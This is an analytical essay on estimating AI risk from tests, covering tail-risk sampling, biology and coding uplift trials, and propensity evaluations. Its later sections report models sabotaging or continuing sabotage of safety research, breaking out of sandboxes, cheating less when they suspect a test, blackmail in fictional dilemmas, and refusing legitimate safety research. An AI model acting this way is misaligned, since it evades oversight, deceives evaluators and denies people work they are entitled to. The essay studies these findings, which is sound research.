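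A single failure can be reassuring. If a risky model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, then over 520 prompts the risky model should fail about five times and the acceptable one two or three times, so one failure suggests that the model is the acceptable one. Kaur describes a clean result in this case as "outweighing" a single failure, which is misleading because both results point towards safety.

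### Sampling failures that rarely happen

Measuring a very low failure rate takes far more trials than finding a single failure. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about ten million runs.

Testers who ask each question only once also miss many harmful answers, because a model's answer to the same prompt varies by chance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when the researchers took only its most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

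Researchers used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and then corrected for the change. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counted as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

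*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the corrected estimate can become very unstable or collapse if the altered model seldom produces some kind of failure that the original does produce. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model and put more of the sampling effort into unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

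A precise estimate of the risk from one prompt may still be a poor guide to the risk from another. Angell and colleagues had a second model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. Estimating a model's risk in use requires combining such rates across many prompts.

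### Extrapolating from the prompts that came closest

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model responds with the bad behaviour. If the behaviour is writing a specific sentence, a developer can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even if the model never writes the sentence during testing.

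Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-worst prompt has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the worst has 10^−4. Prompts ten times as rare have half the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will elicit the harmful behavior once in 100 tries and the worst of 100,000 once in 10, even though nobody saw that behavior in the test.

In general, the method converts each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line

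log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. About one prompt in n should score as high as the worst of n prompts, so setting S to 1/n gives the forecast score, −(log n + b)/a. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, which shows that the upper tails of many different distributions approach this shape.

The researchers generated prompts asking for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tried them on four Claude models. They used the results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. These experiments mostly measured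 the chance that a model would produce one exact harmful sentence, but a model can express the same information in many ways. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key term. There, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether some prompt would produce such an answer more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of queries "only requires slightly more extrapolation". This is too optimistic, because going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, while their experiments covered a factor of about a thousand at most. Small samples can also create false patterns in the tail. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how quickly toxicity scores become rarer as they get more extreme. Disturbing a model's inputs had a large effect in a test of 2,000 prompts, but the effect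 was thirty times smaller with 30,000 prompts. A standard check of how well the curve fitted the data had not caught the problem.

### When real use differs from the test

These calculations apply only to the kinds of prompts in the test. If real users send other kinds, even a perfect record sets no upper limit on failures in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. That mismatch may be acceptable in a test of deliberate attacks, which ordinary traffic doesn't represent either, but nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare with the benchmarks. Running an unreleased model on recorded conversations would bring the test closer to ordinary use, though Eshra and colleagues note that estimates from this method also become less precise when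 failures are very rare.

Jones and colleagues assumed that test prompts and later prompts came from the same distribution. Even then, the test can miss a rare type of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) constructs an example in which 0.32% of prompts are especially effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of them, while a later set of 891 usually contains at least one. A forecast based on a line through the scores of ordinary prompts doesn't account for these attacks, so it is too low.

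They also tried the method on real prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations, forecasting the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. At each model's worst deployment size, the typical forecast was too low for all eleven models, by factors of 5 to 246. This was a hard test because it used only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever did. In a related analysis of one small model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000. More data therefore doesn't guarantee that a forecast will err on the safe side, and a developer can't fix the problem by adding a standard margin.

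Forecasts become even less accurate when the later prompts are of a different kind from the test prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum showed this in a game where a model had to keep a password secret. They drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the later prompts from the other families, and the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. They also proved that two sets of prompts can look almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases.

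The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In the original password game, this cut the squared error about sixtyfold, and it worked about as well when the test contained only the mildest attacks. But the training needed examples of the stronger attacks that would come later, and a developer won't have those for a use nobody has anticipated.

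## Controlled experiments on what models can do

Predicting harm requires predicting what people will do with a model's answers, as well as what the model will write. A developer that fears its model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus can't ask anyone to try, so it tests something safer and infers the danger from the result. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out this reasoning and list its assumptions. The table applies the reasoning to the virus example, with invented numbers. The assumption about the score comes from the statistics of testing, and the others come from Barnett and Thiergart's list.

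| Link | In the virus example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A novice uses the model to make a virus | The developer has thought of every serious route to harm |
| Proxy task | Exam questions on virology | A model that fails the questions could not help make the virus |
| Elicitation | The prompts, tools and computing time the testers use | The testers get as much out of the model as an attacker would |
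| Score | 60% correct | The questions are numerous and varied enough to measure the ability |
| Threshold | Extra safeguards above 50% | Models reach 50% well before they become dangerous |
| Forecast | The next model will stay below 70% | The developer tracks everything that improves models and can predict its effect |

Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify the first three assumptions for misuse by people, if they understand the threat as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify them for an AI system acting on its own, which might find a route to harm that no human had considered. They also know of no method for predicting how far ahead of the danger its warning signs will appear. Even for misuse, the first assumption is weak in practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations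 do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and defend their assumptions, that outside experts review the defence, and that development stop if the defence is inadequate. Publishing the assumptions would take little effort and would help anyone trying to interpret a developer's disclosures. The stopping rule is far more drastic. They say many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, so the rule would immediately halt much of the most advanced development.

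A low score on the proxy task is reassuring only if a model that fails the questions would be no help with the virus, while a high score is alarming only if the answers are most of what a novice lacks. Researchers can check the second condition with an uplift trial, which compares people given the model with people who work without it.

### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology. Some could use several leading models from 2025, and others had only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. The novices with model access beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had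 expert scores.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the model-only score was 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Uplift also depends on what people already have. On one virology task the models gave no measurable uplift, probably because the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper.

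*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help novices with biology tasks in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

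Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This result is consistent with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.24 to 2.62). The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the comparison they planned.

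The same generation of models helped people much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work, although the two studies used different tasks and people. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't tell when a model is wrong and don't know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which may be because laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

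Benchmark scores therefore overstated how much these models would help a novice, as did expert judgement. In a companion survey, specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with access to the models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks.

### What uplift says about cause

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as a ratio:

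U = performance with the model / performance without it

When performance is a success rate, U is a relative risk with success at the task in place of injury, so the formula for the probability of causation, 1 − 1/U, still applies. Suppose a novice succeeds at one of these laboratory tasks with a model's help. If U is 1.4, the chance that he would have failed without it is about 30%. At the top of the range, 2.62, the chance is 62%. The 30% figure would be of little use to a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer, who would need the conversation log. Both figures assume that the model never causes a novice to fail who would have succeeded without it, which is doubtful because the models in the trial often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks.

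If nobody can do the task unaided, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. But a trial can produce an infinite U by chance. If none of 76 unaided people succeeds, the true unaided success rate could still be almost 4%, by the rule of three.

### Why the same gap is bad news for a patient

If people get less out of a model than its test scores suggest, that is reassuring about weapons but worrying about medical advice. The man with the sore knee, for instance, never asked whether ibuprofen was safe with his warfarin. If patients resemble the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study, who often failed to get the models' best answers, a model's score on medical questions will overstate how well it protects them. The study tested people on biology problems and didn't involve patients seeking advice, so it doesn't show how large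 that overstatement would be.

Testing a model alone can overstate the danger to patients when, unlike the man with the ulcer, they have an expert checking its answers. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with a medical model called AMIE. The cardiologists judged that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented details that could matter to a patient's care. But they usually caught these, and their assessments had fewer errors overall when they used the model.

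### Programmers who thought they were faster

The clearest evidence that people misjudge how much a model helps them comes from software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and specialists in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the programmers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

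The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools used by people who already knew the code intimately, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond that. The finding about self-reports has held up better. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they had the earlier result in mind.

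Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include no effect. But many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the work on which AI helps most, and likely underestimates the time saved. METR thinks its programmers are now faster with AI, which is plausible, but it bases this mainly on conversations with them.

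A later pilot avoided the problem by letting everyone use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a program run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This compares the two models but doesn't measure how much either helps someone compared with working without AI. To estimate that, researchers would need a chain of such comparisons, and the errors would accumulate with each one.

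Speeding up one step may also add little to the final result. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. The tools raised coding productivity more than output, and with AI agents this was because colleagues took longer to review the code. A would-be attacker also faces bottlenecks, such as obtaining materials, and a model that speeds up planning may not ease them.

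The gap between models' scores and their performance on real work has not closed with newer models. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### When testers get too little out of a model

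Under-elicitation makes a test misleading in the opposite direction. Testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, so its score understates what it can do. They may write poor prompts, leave out tools that a determined user would have, or allow too little computing time. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly improve through techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power on each answer. So a test that allows little computing power can underestimate a model that somebody else will run with much more.

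Safeguards can also hide a model's capabilities. On one virology benchmark, Zhang and colleagues gave a model no points whenever it refused to answer. The resulting score reasonably reflects what a user would get by asking once, but not what the model could do for someone who had removed its safety training. A model can also strategically underperform on a test.

To address misuse, Barnett and Thiergart propose giving testers more access than attackers will have. The testers get a version without safety training and can train it further on the dangerous task, while the public uses the finished model under monitoring. If the testers still fail, an outsider with less access will probably fail too. This argument works while the developer controls the model. It is much weaker if somebody steals the model or the developer publishes it, because attackers then have the same access and can use techniques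 invented after the test. When a model acts on its own, there is no human attacker to compare the testers with, so they have to get close to the limit of the model's abilities, and nobody yet knows how to show that they have.

A developer can't assume that under-elicitation and real users' difficulties will cancel out. The size of each effect depends on the task and the user, and most tests don't measure either one.

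### What "we cannot rule it out" supports

Developers now often say that they cannot rule out a dangerous capability, as several did about biological weapons in 2025, because they can no longer argue that their models know too little. When a model failed virology questions, its developer could say it was too weak to help someone make a weapon. Zhang and colleagues cite a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which the leading model did better than 94% of expert virologists. The developer of such a model has to argue that high scores don't translate into real help, which exam questions can't establish.

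Uplift trials can rule out a large effect, but finding "no significant difference" isn't enough to do so. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to state in advance how large an effect would matter and then show that the true effect is smaller. To rule out a doubling, for example, the whole confidence interval for the uplift ratio has to lie below 2. The laboratory trial's interval reached 2.62, so it ruled out a fivefold increase but not a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. That threshold seems far too lenient for a pandemic, where even a doubling of the number of people able to start one would be very serious.

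"Cannot rule out" is a good reason to take a precaution that is a small burden compared with the possible harm, such as extra monitoring of biology questions. It is not evidence that the model has helped anyone, and it doesn't indicate how likely the model is to do so. The phrase will also become less informative as models improve, because once it applies to every leading model, a regulator can't use it to identify the most dangerous one.

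Some developers have also run trials with human participants. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found that the models notably improved novices' performance on tasks about acquiring biological weapons. This finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies of such uplift often had only eight to ten participants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

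### The case for capability tests, and the case against

The best argument for capability tests is that a developer can run them before any customer has used the model. Waiting for a first case would be reckless when the harm is a catastrophe of the kind described in California's law. The tests also give an upper bound on what a model can do. If skilled testers with full access and good tools can't get a model to do something, an ordinary user is unlikely to manage it by accident.

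One argument against predicting harm from these experiments is that harm requires not only a capable model but also a person with a motive, the materials and enough patience. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that attempts to provoke harmful answers usually end as soon as the model gives one, before anyone checks whether a person could use the answer or could have found the same information with a web search. A developer can easily mistake a list of alarming answers for a measure of risk.

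The results also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the eight-week laboratory trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. They remain useful as a baseline, but a regulator shouldn't use them to clear a model released today.

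These objections weaken the case for using a capability test to forecast harm. They matter less if the test is used to decide which models need an uplift trial or stronger safeguards, because a false alarm then causes some expense and delay.

### What larger trials would settle, and what they would cost

Detecting a doubling in novices' success rate would require a much larger trial than any so far. If 6.6% of unaided novices succeed, as in the laboratory trial, a trial would need about 530 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise to 13.2% at the usual 5% significance level. That is about 1,050 people in total, seven times as many as took part in the laboratory trial. By the same calculation, detecting a fivefold rise would require only about 55 people per group.

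Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 sessions, or 148 hours. For 1,050 people, this comes to roughly 155,000 hours, and at an assumed $20 an hour their pay alone would be about $3.1 million. Laboratories and staff would add to the cost. METR's first programming trial was far cheaper, using about 490 hours of programmers' time at $150 an hour, or about $74,000.

A leading developer could afford several million dollars, so time is the bigger obstacle. Vaccaro and colleagues note that large trials can take months to plan, run and analyse, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. They suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction crosses a set limit. This approach is sensible but needs many comparable trials. With four past trials and five benchmarks,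 a formula could fit the past results perfectly and still fail to predict a new model's uplift.

They would also accept a safe proxy task if it explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. Nearly three quarters of the variation could then remain unexplained, which is too much for a decision about a pandemic.

METR (2026) tried an easier substitute, using 5,305 records of its staff working with a coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times across seven people. With this method, nobody has to work without AI, but a model's estimates replace the control group, and the programming trial showed that experienced people can estimate the same quantity badly.

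Researchers would learn most from repeating one trial, with the same tasks and the same kind of participants, for each new generation of models. They could then see whether the help novices get with laboratory work is catching up with the help they get with on-screen tasks, and whether rising benchmark scores predict this. The trials should also test models working alone where the task allows, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, to separate what a model can do from what people get out of it.

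## Controlled experiments on how models tend to behave

Developers also need to estimate how often a model misbehaves when it has a choice. In a propensity evaluation, the tester writes a scenario that gives the model a task and a chance to misbehave, such as by cheating or taking a shortcut. For example, an AI agent might have to finish a report by noon and find a colleague's password that would speed up the work.

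Because a model's behaviour varies by chance, the tester runs the scenario many times. A grader, usually another language model, reads each transcript and decides whether the model gave in. If it did so in 12 runs out of 400, the rate is 3%.

Grading errors matter most when the bad behaviour is rare. Suppose the agent uses the password in 10 of 10,000 runs, and the grader catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the honest runs. It will flag about 110 transcripts, so the measured rate will be eleven times the true rate. People can remove the false alarms by reading the flagged transcripts, but they won't find cases the grader missed unless they read some of the others. For this reason, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds.

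### Why the rate depends on the scenario

Suppose a model overlooks a patient's warfarin in 0.1% of conversations when he mentions it alongside his sore knee, and in 4% when he mentioned it nine messages earlier. The overall failure rate depends on how common each kind of conversation is:

overall rate = (share of easy cases × 0.1%) + (share of hard cases × 4%)

A test split evenly between hard and ordinary cases would show a misbehavior rate of about 2%. If only one real conversation in a hundred is a hard case, the rate in use would be about 0.14%. Testers usually choose scenarios that tempt models to misbehave, so a model that misbehaves in 39% of them may do so far less often in ordinary tasks.

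Small details can also change how often a model misbehaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional dilemma in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a drama and acted as AIs do in science fiction.

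### The institute's case study

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model working as a coding and research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. Developers already use models for such work, and sabotage could make later models more dangerous. The study tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

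The researchers built each scenario from four choices:

- the goal of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or better at mathematics
- the method, such as writing training data or summarising experiments
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the model worked alone or with a user

Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 ran each test, writing the user's messages and inventing the output of the software tools. If the tested model refused or said it might be in a test, this evaluator could rewind the conversation and try something else, creating a new branch. A model may say it suspects a test in one branch but not in the next, so the researchers reported how often a behaviour occurred in the last branch, in any branch, and on average across branches.

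The grader flagged a few runs as sabotage. People who read a sample of these runs found that all of them were false alarms, usually because the model had given a reasonable justification for doing less than the best possible job. The institute found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models.

It did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help. They objected to research that would reduce a model's autonomy, for example, or said that an AI shouldn't be involved in training itself. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. A refusal is safer than sabotage because the user can see it. But refusals make the test less informative, since a model that declines the work has no opportunity to sabotage it.

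Refusal rates depend on the scenario, and the same change to a scenario can raise the rate for one model and lower it for another. The researchers had told the evaluator to look for misconduct, and it sometimes turned a harmless task about improving a model's mathematics into one about doing pupils' homework for them. When the researchers removed that instruction, Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate fell but Opus 4.5's rose slightly.

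At least some of this behaviour also occurred outside the test. When a member of the institute's staff asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format these scenarios, it refused. Its stated reason was that it would be assisting research involving deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities. This is only an anecdote, but propensity researchers rarely check test results against real use.

### Signs that the models suspected a test

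Some models said they might be in a test, which is one form of evaluation awareness. Averaged across the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for the early Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the institute couldn't see that model's reasoning. A model that mentions a test may not believe it is in one, and models often went on to treat the situation as real.

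Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, such as a fake-looking tool, from suspicion caused by the task. To check the environment, they reran tasks from real coding sessions by the institute's staff in their simulation. They then showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. The best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could easily identify the sabotage scenarios, often because the tasks were sensitive.

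A model's suspicion that it is being tested may be partly unavoidable, because a sudden request to alter its successor's values is a good reason to suspect a test. Souly and colleagues argue that such a test can still be representative, because the same request would arouse the same suspicion in real use. That holds only if real users make such requests about as often as testers do.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* later tested four newer Claude models on a larger set of 297 scenarios and again found no spontaneous sabotage. The two most recent models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused. If each scenario counted as one independent trial, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the sabotage rate at about 1%. The scenarios share many elements, so the real bound is higher.

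A second test started each model partway through a task that another model had already begun to sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. This situation could arise in a company where one model takes over another's work. But the test is weaker evidence of what a model would start on its own, and all four models could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use when asked.

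### A low rate and frequent suspicion

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested it in a sandbox (a computing environment designed to contain a model's actions) that the company had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

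This apparently large improvement is hard to interpret because models may behave better when they suspect a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a separate test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. A low rate may therefore reveal little about how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

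Let a be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, s its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and u its rate in the others. Then

measured rate = a × s + (1 − a) × u

Suppose Mythos 5.2 had suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios too. The other 4% could account for none, some or all of the misbehaviour, so u could be anywhere from zero to 3.1/4, or 78%. A low overall rate can therefore be very weak evidence of how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The 96% comes from a different test, so this range is not an estimate of how Mythos 5.2 behaves.

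How much this matters depends on how often the model suspects a test in real use. If it does so as often as in the experiment, s and u combine in the same proportions, and the measured rate is a fair guide to similar situations. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) notes that some models say they are in a simulation even when they are in real use.

### Does suspicion change what a model does?

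A model could suspect that it is being tested and still behave exactly as it otherwise would, which cheema (2026) calls evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a grader judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because readers need that information to interpret the 3.1%.

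The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), which gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

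This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The added sentence cut cheating by a factor of about five, while the sandbox rate fell by a factor of more than twelve between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. If suspicion had a similar effect in the sandbox, it would explain only part of the fall. But the true effect of suspicion could be larger, because Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in many of the runs without the sentence.

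Researchers can also alter a model's internal awareness that it is being tested. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that covert harmful behaviour rose when this awareness was suppressed and fell when it was added. This agrees with peralice's result and suggests that tests tend to understate the danger of models that suspect they are being tested.

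A model can register that it is in a test without saying so, so counting stated suspicions can't show how often models recognize tests. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The classifier separated test prompts from real ones and correctly identified existing safety tests as tests. This shows that the model's internal activity contains information about whether it is being tested, but not that the model acts on that information.

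### Training on the test

A developer can also lower a model's measured rate of misbehavior by training it on cases like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with three fictional dilemmas that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model did so in 22% of runs on average, and training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%.

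Training worked much better when the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning. The rate dropped to about 3%, and to about 1% with more examples. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common overall.

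Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice worked better. These conversations were much less like the test, in which the AI itself faces the dilemma, but they reduced the rate of bad behavior on the test by as much as the larger set of test-like examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on an audit. So the problem with the test-like training was that it was too narrow, and a low score after broader training deserves more trust.

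Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had given the narrower kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Some of its training cases offered a chance to sabotage another AI's work, which makes its clean record in the institute's sabotage study a little less reassuring. Anyone relying on a near-zero rate of misbehavior needs to know whether the developer trained the model on similar cases.

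### Graders who know the patient

Even if the model behaves in the test exactly as it would in use, a grader may misjudge how dangerous its answer is. Ibuprofen twice a day is ordinary advice for a sore knee, so a grader who doesn't know that the user takes warfarin would probably accept it.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured this effect. They put 48 questions about health and personal finance, based on Reddit posts, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A language model graded the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for one of these clients.

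Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Answers to health questions also scored about a point lower for clients of medium vulnerability. For clients of low vulnerability, the scores stayed the same or rose slightly. An average over all users would therefore hide the lower scores for the most vulnerable clients.

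The questions contained nothing about the client, so a model could have given a safer answer only by asking or covering more possibilities. In a second study, the researchers added up to five facts about the client to each question. In one version, they chose the facts users said they were most likely to mention, and in the other, they chose the facts professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither version fully closed the gap between the two kinds of score.

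The size of the drop is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not systematically check the grades against those of human experts, and a grader that has just read about a client's poverty and illness may mark any answer down. But a drop is plausible, and the researchers found one for all three models and both subjects. The drop also matters in court, where the question is whether an answer was dangerous for this man. A developer that had tested its model only with generic graders could have an excellent safety score but no evidence that the model's answers were safe for patients on warfarin.

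### What the tests are still good for

Tests can be useful even if they don't measure how often a model misbehaves in real use. If Mythos 5 left a weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, its developer had a problem to fix, even if the rate would be different elsewhere. And if a model misbehaves even when it suspects a test, we have little reason to expect it to behave better when it doesn't suspect one.

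A failure in a test is worth investigating even if the model called the test a simulation and may have taken the whole situation for fiction. UK AISI advises evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour on those grounds, and it has a strong reason. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) explains that during one of its cyber tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, a kind of failure that pre-release audits had missed.

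Using these tests to rank models is harder to defend. Giving two models the same scenarios and grader removes some of the problems, but the comparison is fair only if suspicion of being tested affects both about equally. On peralice's benchmark of opportunities to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Yet peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, so a buyer who chose Fable 5.2 because of the benchmark might not get a more honest model.

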